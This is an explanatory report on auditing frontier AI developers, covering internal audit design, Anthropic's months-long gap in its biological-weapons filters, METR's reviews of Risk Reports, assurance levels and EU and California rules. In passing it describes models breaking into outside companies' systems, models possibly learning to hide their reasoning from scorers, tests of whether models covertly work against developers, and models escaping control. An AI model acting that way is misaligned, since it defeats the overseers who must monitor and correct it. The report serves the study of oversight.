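Schuett also discusses three limits, one of which is that audits can delay releases. OpenAI spent six months on safety work before releasing GPT-4, and Schuett thinks auditors would probably have found flaws in some of its methods, which could have added weeks or months. Schuett replies that delay can be in a company's own interest, and gives the example of Alphabet, which lost about $100bn of market value after its chatbot Bard made mistakes in a public demonstration. But auditors concentrating on catastrophic risks might never have checked a chatbot's facts, which weakens the example.

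Senior managers can also capture the unit through informal influence, even when it is formally independent. The benefits of internal audit also depend on the auditors' skill. Few people know both AI and auditing, so Schuett recommends hiring both auditors and AI specialists and training each group in the other's field.

### What to audit, and who should do it

Schuett left open how a developer would set up such a unit. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, compare the options. They begin with three levels that auditors could examine:

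| Level | Typical question | How fast findings go out of date | Cost and disruption | What the audit can miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | Do tests find dangerous abilities, and do filters withstand attack? | Fast | High | Theft of the model |
| Surrounding systems | Do access controls, monitoring and incident response work in live use? | Moderately fast | Medium | How dangerous the model is |
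| Governance | Do the right people make decisions with the right information? | Slowly | Low | Technical safeguards that have failed |

A company that wanted reassurance with little effort would choose the bottom row. Gomez and colleagues warn against relying on that row alone, and cite the 2017 data breach at the credit agency Equifax. Equifax had risk registers and policies for handling incidents, but it did not fix known weaknesses in its software, and attackers exploited them.

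Choosing between in-house and outside auditors involves a trade-off between independence and secrecy. A company's own auditors know its systems and can examine sensitive material without taking it outside, but outsiders may doubt their impartiality. Engineers who move into internal audit also need a cooling-off period before they audit safeguards they helped build. An outside firm can start quickly and looks more independent, but it needs access to the company's secrets. It may also be lenient with a client that buys its consultancy services.

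Gomez and colleagues favour a mixture of in-house and outsourced audit, in which a permanent head of audit brings in outside specialists when needed and limits what each one sees. The arrangement can change as a company grows. Monzo, a British bank, began with fully outsourced internal audit, then shared the work, and had brought most of it in-house by 2024. When the work is shared, though, each side may think the other is responsible for a finding, which is the problem the Three Lines model is supposed to solve.

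### How often, and with what access

Companies in most industries audit high-risk areas about once a year and low-risk areas every two or three years. In late 2025, Gomez and colleagues estimated that major AI releases were about 110 days apart, so an annual audit would examine roughly one release in three. Quarterly audits would keep up with releases better, but each one takes time from the safety engineers whose work is being audited. Gomez and colleagues would reserve quarterly audits for the fastest-changing risks and for the period after a serious incident. If a problem arises suddenly, auditors can do a narrower review in six to eight weeks.

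Continuous auditing uses software to check controls all the time. It can find a fault within hours and spares staff repeated requests for documents, but it is expensive to build, and somebody has to check that the software works. It suits questions that a computer can answer from records, such as whether every login used two forms of identification, but not questions of judgement, such as whether the directors understood a risk before accepting it.

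Auditors also need access to information, which Gomez and colleagues divide into four kinds:

- Structural information, such as organisation charts and board minutes, shows who is supposed to decide.
- Procedural information, such as manuals and test methods, shows how a safeguard is supposed to work.
- Operational information, such as interviews and incident records, shows what staff do in practice.
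- Technical information, such as system logs, code and the model itself, shows what the machines do.

The first two let auditors judge whether a control would work if everyone followed the design, but auditors need the other two to judge whether it works in practice. Boeing had written procedures for the 737 MAX, but audits of operations found that staff systematically failed to follow them.

The most revealing information is also the most dangerous to share, because a thief who obtained a model could run it without safeguards. Companies can limit access instead of refusing it. For example, OpenAI gave Apollo Research, an outside group that studies deceptive behaviour in AI, access to the internal reasoning of two models for a limited time and at a limited rate. If auditors still can't see enough, professional standards allow them to offer only "limited assurance", and they should tell the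 board what they could not check.

Gomez and colleagues had no established audit unit at a frontier developer to study, so they base their comparisons on other industries and general auditing standards. Their ratings of cost and disruption are reasonable guesses that the first developer to set up such a unit could test.

### Planning audits in five stages

In risk-based planning, auditors examine the areas where residual risk is highest. Gomez and colleagues illustrate this with the example of outsiders who use a model for a catastrophic cyberattack.

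In the first stage, auditors learn what the company is trying to do and how much risk its board accepts. They then assess the risks, usually by likelihood and impact, and list them in a register. In the third stage, they trace how each risk could lead to harm and note every point where a control should stop it. For the cyberattack, these points include the tests for hacking ability, the filter on the model's answers, the monitoring of users, the incident response team, and the decision to release the model. Each is a possible subject for an audit.

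The fourth stage is a plan for the board to approve. The example allots 100 days to the hacking tests, 100 to the filter and 80 to incident response. At about 220 working days a year, these three audits would occupy one full-time auditor and part of another. Auditing the work on biological weapons or theft would take more time.

Finally, the auditors carry out the audit and report what they find. They might discover, for example, that the company deletes conversation records before investigators can use them to determine the cause of an incident. They would then recommend keeping records of flagged sessions for longer, such as 90 days. Their report names the managers responsible for the fix and sets a deadline, and the auditors later ask for evidence that the fix was made. This follow-up is needed because companies can be slow to act on audit warnings, as HBOS was when its auditors warned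 about unclear roles.

If auditors use the company's risk matrix to decide where to look, they will neglect whatever the matrix underrates. They can guard against this by making their own list of risks and spending, say, a tenth of their time on areas chosen at random.

### Auditing a risk matrix

An auditor of the matrix itself might start with the kind of gaps found in the sample register from Gomez and colleagues. Three of its five risks score 15: a catastrophic cyberattack, theft of a model by a foreign state, and help with weapons. If the scores come from multiplying two numbers from 1 to 5, then on the bands in the earlier payments example, a 15 could mean a 1–10% chance of losing more than $1bn (3 × 5) or a better-than-even chance of losing $10–100m (5 × 3). The register also gives no date of last assessment for three of the five risks. It is only an illustration, but an auditor who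 found these gaps in a real register would ask for the two separate scores and the missing dates.

To test the band definitions, auditors could give the same written scenario to five assessors working separately. If the answers fell into three different bands, the definitions would be too vague to support a limit. Auditors would also check that each band is defined with numbers and a time period, and that assessors add up the probabilities of all the routes to the same disaster.

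To check the evidence, auditors could choose 20 risk ratings at random and trace each back to its source. They may find that a test result came from an earlier version of the model, or from one without the tools that customers will have. They may also find that a number repeated across several documents, each citing the last, started as one person's guess.

To check overrides, auditors could list every rating that changed in the month before a release, with the direction of the change, the reason and the person who approved it. If 18 of 20 changes were downward, that would be suspicious but not proof of pressure, because companies often add safeguards shortly before release. The auditors would need to check whether new evidence justified each reduction.

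Auditors can compare the ratings of individual safeguards with their actual failures, even if there have been no catastrophes to compare ratings with. If assessors gave each of 20 safeguards a 5% chance of failing for more than a week in a given year, they should expect about one such failure. The chance of four or more would be less than 2% if the ratings were accurate and the failures independent. So if four safeguards did fail, the assessors were probably too optimistic, and any catastrophe estimate that relied on the 5% figure would be too low.

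Auditors should also check whether the risk register listed each incident before it happened. A missing entry is a worse sign than a rating that was too low, because calibration can only improve estimates that someone has made. Anthropic would have failed this check on its contractor platforms.

### Eleven months without a filter

Anthropic uses blocking classifiers, filters meant to stop conversations that seek help with a biological weapon. From May 2025, when it first released models with these filters, until April 2026, the filters did not block anything on the platforms where contractors talk to its models and rate their answers. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges, according to The Next Web, which cites the company's August Risk Report. Outside vendors vetted the contractors, and many of the vendors' checks were too weak to exclude the attackers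 the filters were meant to stop.

The cause was a setting intended for internal use. It turned off the blocking and also stopped the system from recording alerts or sending them to reviewers. Anyone who checked the alerts would have seen none from these platforms, whether or not contractors had asked dangerous questions.

Anthropic discovered the gap after publishing its February Risk Report, according to Clubic's *Anthropic découvre un trou de 11 mois dans la sécurité* (2026). Neither news account names the person or team that found it. An outside tip in April 2026 was about a separate problem, in which a few contractors had gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's models.

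The company then had its Claude Sonnet 5 model search every message that people had sent during the period. The search flagged 1,197 conversations as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, 378 came from exercises in which testers deliberately attacked the model, and 62 came from elsewhere. Staff read those 62 and a random 30 from the exercises. They found no clearly concerning misuse, but a handful of conversations contained material that could be used for both harmless and harmful purposes.

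This is reassuring if Sonnet 5 missed very little. The best check would use conversations already known to be dangerous. If Anthropic had separate records of its attack exercises, it could count how many of those the search had flagged. Reading a random sample of the unflagged conversations could not settle the question. By the rule of three, finding nothing dangerous in 3,000 of them would still allow a rate of one in 1,000, or about 133,000 of the 133 million exchanges.

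Anthropic considers it very unlikely that the gap increased the real-world risk, yet it raised its assessment of the February risk from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz thinks the company was right to worry mainly that this mistake made other undiscovered mistakes more likely. The February report had not treated the contractor platforms as a source of risk, so its rating assumed protection that part of the traffic did not have.

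### Which line should have caught it

The first line had the earliest opportunity to catch this, because whoever connected the contractor platforms to the models could have sent a test message and seen whether the filter responded. Researchers sometimes have good reasons to use a model without filters, but each exemption should have an owner, a stated purpose and an expiry date.

The second line should have noticed this by February, because the people preparing the report needed a list of every way to access the models, and the safeguards on each, before rating the risk from biological weapons. A team can examine a filter in great detail without asking which conversations pass through it.

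Internal auditors could have found the gap by comparing the number of exchanges the company's models handled with the number the filter recorded. The 133 million exchanges come to about 12 million a month. If, for illustration, the models handled a billion exchanges a month, the filter's records would show only 988 million. The difference would be obvious without anyone reading a conversation or seeing how the filter works, so this check avoids most of the conflict between access and secrecy.

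Internal audit should then break the total down by route, because an average hides a route that the filter doesn't cover. A filter that covers 98.8% of traffic and catches 99% of the dangerous requests it screens will stop about 97.8% of all dangerous requests if they are spread evenly across traffic, but none of those sent through the uncovered route.

Each week, auditors could also send a harmless message through every route, with the filter set to recognise it. If no alert reached the reviewers, either the filter or the alert system would be broken. For both checks, auditors should build the list of routes from server records and vendor contracts, because a list from the safety team might leave out the same platforms that the February report did.

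An annual audit might have come too late, since the episode lasted less than a year. An automatic daily count could have revealed it on the second day. Continuous auditing suits this case because the check is simple and skipping it has serious consequences.

The August report describes other, similar failures. Filters that should have kept certain research transcripts out of Anthropic's training data were misconfigured for several generations of models, and nobody noticed. The company also found that its training process had sometimes exposed models' private reasoning to the system that scored their answers, which may teach models to hide what they are thinking. Mowshowitz quotes the company's admission that it had believed almost all such leaks were gone before it found more. An auditor would have kept that finding open until someone showed that the fix worked.

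### Whether internal audit reduces risk

Evidence from other industries is encouraging but indirect. Schuett cites studies that associate internal audit with stronger controls, better fraud prevention and better financial results. These associations do not show that the auditors caused the improvements, because well-run companies may be more likely to have good auditors.

The German survey by Carcello and others comes closer because it compared audited with unaudited units, and managers perceived a larger fall in risk in the audited ones. But under risk-based planning, auditors visit the units that look riskiest, and some of those have only had a bad year. If a unit's risk score is normally 5 and happens to reach 8, it will probably fall back whether or not auditors visit. A fair comparison needs audited and unaudited units that started with similar risks and histories.

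Perceived risk is also a poor measure of an auditor's success. Discovering Anthropic's filter gap raised the company's risk rating, although closing the gap made its models safer. By the Carcello study's measure, an audit that found the gap might have counted as a failure, and one that missed it and reassured everyone would have counted as a success.

A developer could run a better test on itself by choosing half of its safeguards at random for audit in the first six months, then having a separate team check all of them for faults. If the audited half had far fewer faults, the audits had probably helped. The test would measure the audits' effect on faults in safeguards, which the company's catastrophe estimates depend on, but it would still not measure their effect on catastrophes.

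### What is known about the leading developers

None of the frontier AI developers appeared to have an internal audit unit when Schuett revised the paper in 2024, though Schuett had only public information and companies may not announce such units. In December 2025, Gomez and colleagues found that outside checks on developers still consisted mainly of security certifications and tests of particular model abilities. They saw little evidence that anyone was giving assurance about governance or compliance with safety frameworks.

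The July 2026 version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy has sections on governance and external review but none on internal audit. A company can have an audit unit without mentioning it in a safety policy, so Anthropic may still have one. Internal audit is standard at listed companies, so a developer preparing to sell shares to the public will probably need an audit unit. Its board would decide separately whether the auditors examine the filters meant to block help with weapons as well as the accounts.

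Since April 2026, Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body outside management that helps choose the company's directors, has been able to request an external review of a Risk Report and approve the reviewers. The company must also brief the trust regularly. The trust had not requested a review of the August report when Anthropic published it. Its members could better judge when to request a review if they also heard from auditors who did not work for the managers giving the briefings.

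## What external auditors and evaluators can establish

Internal auditors can tell a board whether a safeguard works, but the company employs them, so people outside it have good reason to want external assurance, in which an outside body assesses the company's claims and controls. How much this establishes depends on which of several quite different tasks the outside body performed.

### Four jobs that people call an audit

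| Job | What the assessor examines | What the assessor can conclude |
|---|---|---|
| Testing a model | The model's answers and actions on set tasks | The model can do at least this much |
| Checking compliance | Records of what the company decided, and when | The company followed its own framework, or broke it |
| Testing controls | Safeguards in live use over some period | The safeguards worked, or failed, on the cases sampled |
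| Reviewing a risk argument | The company's reasoning and evidence | The evidence supports the rating, or does not |

An assessor who does one of these jobs learns little about the others. Under its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic commissions a third party about once a year to check whether it followed its main procedures. The policy limits this check to "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes". The filters against biological weapons were off on the contractor platforms when the right people approved the February 2026 Risk Report. A reviewer could truthfully report that approval, but only someone testing the controls would have noticed that the filters were off.

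Most outside work on Anthropic's Risk Reports has been of the fourth kind, and METR has done much of it. Bowman and colleagues published the company's pilot report in October 2025, and Anthropic released two reviews with it, one by its own staff and one by METR. METR saw both the redacted and the unredacted drafts for its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025).

### A survey of 16 employees

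In February 2026, Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as very low, arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 could not easily do the job of the company's entry-level researchers. The model had already reached the top of the scale on most of the relevant tests, so Anthropic relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees.

METR's *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, published in May, examines that survey. Work began on 6 March, when Anthropic gave a small METR team an unpublished document about its evidence and let the team question staff in a shared chat channel. METR also had answers to more than two dozen questions from an earlier review. METR picked out the report's main claims and judged whether Anthropic had given enough information about each, whether the reasoning was sound, and whether METR agreed.

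The survey's most important question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 45%. Employees read at the start of the survey that their answers were a main input to ruling the capability in or out, and one heading was about abilities "that we don't expect to see". METR thought this wording might nudge people towards reassuring answers.

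Five of the 16 nevertheless gave a higher answer at first. Anthropic contacted those five to clarify what they meant, then reported that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR saw only summaries of these conversations and had no reason to think that Anthropic had pressed anyone hard. But because Anthropic followed up only on the higher answers, it would have missed any of the other 11 participants who had misread the question and answered too low.

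METR also objected to inferring the rating from the survey, because AI could speed up research enormously without fully automating it, for example by doing all the engineering, experiments and analysis while people chose the direction. Anthropic had treated the automation of AI research as an early warning of automation in other fields, such as weapons development, without arguing that AI research would be automated first.

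METR would probably have disagreed with the rating if it had relied only on the report's evidence. It agreed because of its own tests of Opus 4.6 and because months of public use had produced no credible report that the model had automated a dangerous field of research.

A reviewer can accept a rating but reject the case for it. Suppose, using invented figures, that a reviewer starts with a 5% suspicion that the model can replace researchers. Employees would give reassuring answers 90% of the time if it could not and 60% if it could, so the survey lowers the suspicion only to about 3.4%. If the model could replace researchers, there would be perhaps a 5% chance of hearing nothing about it after months of public use. Hearing nothing lowers the suspicion further, to under 0.2%. The rating is right, but the survey adds very little support for it.

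The public record came after the release of Opus 4.6, so it could not have justified that release. When Anthropic rates its next model before release, it will have survey answers but no public record to make up for their weakness.

METR recommended letting employees state any percentage, surveying more of them in neutral language, and tracking earlier signs of acceleration, such as spending on research. It expected Anthropic to correct the claim about the missing answer, so it wrote two versions of the review, one of the report as it stood and one that allowed for the correction. Anthropic did not use its right to veto publication and made no redactions.

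### Low risk because the models are limited

Jurkovic and colleagues, who reviewed the misalignment section of the August report for METR, call their work "relatively lightweight". They had only the internal version of the report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to rate the risk as low, mainly because the models were not capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave much less weight to the company's safeguards and to its training of models to behave well.

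The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one. They therefore accepted the rating, as METR had in May, but not that the company could have known it was right. If the risk is low because of a model's limits, the rating may not hold as models improve. Each new model then needs a fresh assessment, and the reviewers distrusted the methods for making one.

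The reviewers found examples in the internal report, missing from the public version, that led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. This finding could only have come from people with access to the internal report.

Anthropic could again have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it, but did neither. Its comments led to minor changes that did not affect the conclusions.

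### More access, more redactions

METR had far more access for its next project, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which draws on interviews with employees and about 11 weeks of internal data. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR found that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier, and believed that help from AI explained much of the change. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* gives an uncertainty range of about 1.3 to three times. Anthropic's policy sets its threshold for automated research at roughly a doubling, so the range extends both below and above it.

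Readers could not check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and to publish a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. Much of the redacted evidence was open to more than one interpretation, so readers who saw it might have drawn a different conclusion.

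Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a statement reported in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that publishing the causes of the speed-up would give rivals a roadmap and so increase the danger METR was worried about. The argument is reasonable, and it would apply to almost any strong evidence about AI that speeds up AI research. If Anthropic is right, the public will have to rely on the judgement of the few people who have seen the data.

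Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, had warned of this six weeks earlier in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026). Cotra thinks it is too early to speak of "auditing", because companies do not make standardised claims that anyone could verify and researchers have no settled method for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. A good score on an alignment test may mean only that training taught the model to pass such tests. In Cotra's view, researchers can develop proper standards only by debating evidence that all of them can see.

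### Anthropic's terms for external review

Anthropic's policy describes external review of Risk Reports as an experiment. It requires external review only when a report covers a model that has crossed the threshold for automated AI research and the public version leaves out so much that an outside safety researcher could not tell whether to agree with the report.

Anthropic decides whether a model has crossed the threshold. Cotra, whom Mowshowitz quotes, reads METR's November findings as showing that a model had crossed it. If Anthropic disagrees, the review remains optional unless the Long-Term Benefit Trust asks for it.

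When a full review takes place, the policy's terms are fairly strong. Reviewers must understand how tests for dangerous abilities can mislead. They and their organisation may not have a financial stake in Anthropic, and nobody working on the review may be related to, in a relationship with or living with an employee. The trust must approve the choice of reviewer. Reviewers see the whole report apart from anything the company must withhold for legal reasons. They judge its evidence and reasoning, and whether the public redactions were reasonable. They must keep confidential information secret but can otherwise publish what they like, including criticism of the company's conduct. METR had no such guarantee in May or October, when Anthropic held a veto.

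The timing of the review is weaker, because the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer have normally approved the report by the time comments are due. A reviewer receives the report within a week of the board getting it, and Anthropic asks for comments within 30 days. The review can therefore embarrass the two officers but comes too late to inform their decision. Anthropic says it will try to have reviews finished before the board sees the report.

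These terms also entitle a reviewer to the report, but not to the records behind it. The policy adds only that the company expects to spend some time answering questions. With this access, a reviewer can find a gap in the report's argument but can't detect that someone has switched off a filter.

### Levels of assurance

In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) propose four AI Assurance Levels so that readers know how deep an assessment went before they rely on it. At AAL-1, which they regard as the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them and can draw conclusions mainly about a particular system. AAL-2 requires auditors to see more unpublished information, rely less on the company's statements, and examine risks across the company more widely. Auditors assume still less at AAL-3 and AAL-4, and at AAL-4 they could rule out that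 the company had deceived them about anything important.

Under the proposal, all frontier AI should start at AAL-1, and the leading companies should aim for AAL-2 soon. Nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at the two highest levels. On this scale, the October review of a single company document belongs near the bottom, while the November assessment, which used interviews and internal data, is closer to AAL-2.

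Below AAL-4 on this scale, every favourable conclusion depends partly on the company having been honest. That is tolerable when an auditor is looking for mistakes, but less so when the company has a reason to mislead, such as a product worth billions awaiting approval.

Brundage and colleagues also want each audit to state the conditions under which it is valid, and to expire when those conditions change. They would combine occasional deep reviews of matters that change slowly, such as governance, with automatic monitoring of settings that can change quickly. Several of the paper's contributors work for METR, Apollo Research or Transluce, which do this kind of assessment and would gain influence if companies adopted the plan. Companies and regulators should therefore also hear from people with nothing to gain, though the contributors' interest is no reason to reject the plan.

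### OpenAI's four evaluators

In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with four outside groups. It was under pressure at the time. Its models had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and California had sued, alleging that this was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* sets out the assignments:

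| Evaluator | Assignment |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI's safeguards would notice |
| METR | Two assessments, of alignment and of monitoring, centred on OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) |
| Transluce | What OpenAI's own alignment tests miss, and how to improve them |
| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training, to help find and fix faults |

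Depending on the assignment, evaluators may see unreleased versions of models, source code, training data and monitoring systems, and may talk to the engineers. This goes well beyond the fourth assignment. Apollo will test both models and controls, and METR's work on monitoring could reveal a safeguard that works on paper but not in practice. However, none of the four assignments checks whether OpenAI followed its own Preparedness Framework.

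Goodfire's role is the least like an auditor's. It will publish its findings, but its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, and it will help them correct their models. Under the Three Lines model, this is support for the first line. Goodfire may well make the models safer, but someone else should judge whether it has succeeded.

### Who chooses, who pays and who publishes

Financial audit is the obvious comparison, because investors also have to rely on outsiders who have seen a company's private records.

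| Question | Auditor of a listed company's accounts | METR at Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the assessor? | Usually the board's audit committee | Anthropic |
| Who pays? | The company | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies access and model use |
| Can the company block publication? | No | Yes for the May and October reviews; no under the newer terms |
| What standard applies? | Detailed accounting and auditing rules | None that is settled |
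| Who checks the assessor? | A regulator | Nobody with comparable powers |

Scripps News reports that METR takes no payment from the companies it assesses. But they give it free access to their models and tokens, the units in which companies meter model use, and METR uses these for its own research and engineering as well as for evaluations. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that an evaluator should not be financially or operationally dependent on the company. METR's free use of the models it studies makes it at least somewhat dependent on their makers.

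Personal ties are a bigger concern in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), which concludes that METR is not a meaningful check. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. SE Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw if the rules for accountants applied. Anthropic's policy excludes relatives, partners and housemates but not friends. Still, METR's reviewers found against Anthropic's reasoning in both May and October, which is some evidence that friendship has not made them lenient.

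Not all of Anthropic's external evaluators can publish freely. Since October, six METR employees have had company laptops, office space and access to internal systems similar to that of Anthropic's own risk staff, according to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*. They can publish without prior approval, and Anthropic can remove only limited kinds of information, such as customer data, legally privileged material and some details of how its models are built. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* describes two lower tiers. Evaluators in the middle tier see less but can also publish freely. Those in the lowest tier, including the biosecurity group SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's permission to publish.

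The lowest tier is flawed because it lets a company choose which reviews the public sees. If a company allows only the eight favourable reviews out of ten narrow ones to be published, the public will be misled even if each published review is accurate. Anthropic could avoid suspicion of selective publication by listing every review it commissions, including those it does not allow the reviewers to publish.

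The November redactions came from a project that began before these terms. Evidence about what speeds up research does not obviously fit any category CNA lists, so the next report on the subject will show how narrow the new limits are in practice.

There are also very few people who can do this work. METR is now assessing both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covered those two, Google and Meta earlier in the year. The security specialist Jacob Krell points out in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people with an employee's access also have as much to read as an employee, and will spend most of their time keeping up. If one small group checks every leading developer, anything it tends to overlook will go unnoticed at all of them. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting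 more auditors and setting up a body to inspect them, like the one that has overseen American accounting firms since the Enron scandal.

Financial auditors can also check a client's claims with third parties, for example by asking its bank to confirm how much money is in an account. Regulation alone cannot give AI evaluators this advantage. An evaluator who wants to know whether a developer has disclosed every dangerous incident can usually ask only the developer.

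### What outsiders add, and what they never see

Preparing for an external evaluation can help a developer find problems it had overlooked, even before the evaluators start work. Anthropic's first search of its own records missed the transcripts of the fourth break-in, and the company found them while collecting material to send to METR.

Anthropic then widened the search to about 481 million transcripts. An automated scan for signs of internet access flagged 9.2 million, which Claude reviewed. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as serious. This is encouraging, but by the reasoning behind the rule of three, a search that catches only about 47% of such incidents would still find all four about 5% of the time (0.47⁴ ≈ 0.05). An outside team could measure the share it catches by hiding 100 realistic break-ins among the transcripts and counting how many the search finds.

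Internal auditors are better placed than outsiders to check a filter every day, and they know which systems exist. Outsiders can compare companies and tell the public when managers ignore a warning. Internal auditors could prove that a list of transcripts or access routes is complete, and outsiders could then choose items from it at random to examine.

Even a careful evaluator can reach a confident but wrong conclusion without a complete list of the company's platforms. If an evaluator reads 3,000 randomly chosen conversations from those a company provides and finds nothing dangerous, that result is no evidence about conversations on a platform the company forgot to include. Anthropic's February report left out the contractor platforms, so someone reviewing its argument about biological weapons would have had little reason to ask about them. METR did not review that part of the report.

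Outside testers can introduce faults too. One outside partner built all the cybersecurity tests in which Claude models broke into real systems. An ITPro headline attributes incidents at Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic to misconfigurations at a single testing firm. A developer that relies on outside testers therefore has to audit them too.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. Krell thinks the comparison counts against the company, because bank examiners work in bigger teams and have decades of established practice. Bank regulators also have the legal power to compel a bank to hand over documents. If Anthropic refuses to hand over a document, METR can tell the public, but as SE Gyges points out, Anthropic can take away any authority METR has.

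## What current rules and pledges require

Only governments can give outsiders the power to make a developer hand over documents or delay a release. The EU's Code of Practice, California's SB 53 and the accord that six companies signed at the White House in September 2026 all deal with severe risks from AI. Their requirements differ greatly, mainly in whether a developer must estimate likelihood, set a risk tolerance, separate the three lines and obtain independent assurance, and whether it is accountable to anyone if it fails to comply.

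### Risk tiers in the EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on companies that offer the most advanced general-purpose models in Europe, and those companies can show that they comply by following the Code of Practice. The code's safety chapter is Samwald, Bengio and colleagues' *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*. Signing the code is voluntary, but the Act binds companies whether or not they sign. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed in 2025, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta declined.

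Signatories must estimate, in words or numbers, the probability and severity of each "systemic risk", the Code's term for large-scale harm from the most capable models. One example in the Code is a matrix that combines "probability: unlikely" with "impact: high", and another uses percentages and euros. A single verbal score such as "moderate" is also allowed, so Anthropic's "very low" would probably qualify. Companies must therefore produce an estimate, but it need not be one that a board could compare with a numerical limit.

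The Code defines risk tolerance mainly through capability thresholds, or "systemic risk tiers". Companies must define tiers for four dangers: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; large cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Each tier must be measurable, and at least one must exceed the model's current capabilities. Companies describe the safeguards each tier requires and justify why those safeguards keep the risk acceptable. They also decide what level of risk is acceptable, because the Code sets no maximum probability of harm.

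The company must add a safety margin for weak tests, later improvements to the model, and safeguards that someone evades or switches off. Suppose a tier starts where a model completes 60% of a set of hacking tasks, and a new model completes 54%. If users later got earlier models to score up to eight points higher than the company's testers had, the company should treat the new model as having reached the tier.

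A risk matrix usually leaves open whether a company's overall systemic risk is acceptable. The Code requires companies to judge this as well as each risk separately, so ten small risks should not pass merely because each one is small. However, the Code gives no method for adding them up.

Companies must also forecast when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier they have yet reached. Models cross tiers far more often than they cause catastrophes, so these forecasts can be checked. If a company gave ten independent date ranges, each with a stated 80% chance of being right, and only four were right, it would almost certainly be overconfident. A well-calibrated forecaster would do that badly less than 1% of the time. That record would be a reason to distrust the company's catastrophe estimates too.

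If a company finds a risk unacceptable, it must withhold, restrict or withdraw the model as necessary, and it must add safeguards and reassess the risk before going ahead.

### How the Code divides responsibility

Commitment 8 of the Code closely follows the Three Lines model. A board committee or other independent body oversees risk management. Executives such as the head of research own the risks as the first line. A chief risk officer or similar executive supports and monitors them as the second line, and must not also run research or product development. A head of internal audit or similar role gives the board assurance.

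A company that adopts this whole arrangement is presumed to have met the requirement. It can instead divide the duties in another way that suits its structure. Somebody must provide internal assurance, but the general rule mentions internal audit only "if available", and even the recommended arrangement allows an undefined "equivalent". A developer could therefore sign without setting up an audit unit. How well its substitute works depends on whether the reviewers report to the managers whose work they review.

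The Code is firmer about outside testing. A company that releases a model without involving independent external evaluators must explain which exemption applies. Evaluators must be financially, operationally and managerially independent of the company. After release, the company must normally give some outside evaluators free access to the model, including a version with the fewest safeguards, and usually may not delay their findings by more than 30 business days. These rules cover the testing of models, but the Code requires external assurance about how the company manages risk only "as appropriate".

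The AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, receives more than the public does. By the time a model goes on sale, the company must normally send the office a report, redacted only where national security law requires it. The report explains why the company accepted the risk and what would invalidate that reasoning. It also includes at least five random samples from each relevant test, which makes it harder for a company to show only its best results.

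Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to evaluate models itself, restrict their sale and fine companies up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15m, whichever is higher, as The Next Web reported that month. Using these powers well takes expert staff. In a statement published with the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting called for the office's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people. They had written the chapter assuming that only about 5–15 companies would have to follow these rules, and warned that the Act's threshold for computing power could soon cover hundreds of models. The office might then lack the time to read the reports it receives, even if they are complete.

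### California's SB 53

California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. The law firm Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) describes it as the first American law on the safety of frontier AI. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. Most of the duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500m.

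California's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1bn in damage. The harm must come from a single incident in which the model gives expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carries out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

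California's threshold for a catastrophe is much lower than some companies' own. An incident that killed 500 people would meet it but would fall short of the thousands of deaths in OpenAI's 2025 definition of severe harm. In the UK's national register, 51 deaths would only be "moderate".

The law is much vaguer about likelihood. If a model has a 0.1% chance of contributing to 10,000 deaths, the expected toll is ten deaths, but the statute does not settle whether a chance that small is "material". Two developers could agree on the probability of a risk and still disagree about whether the law covers it.

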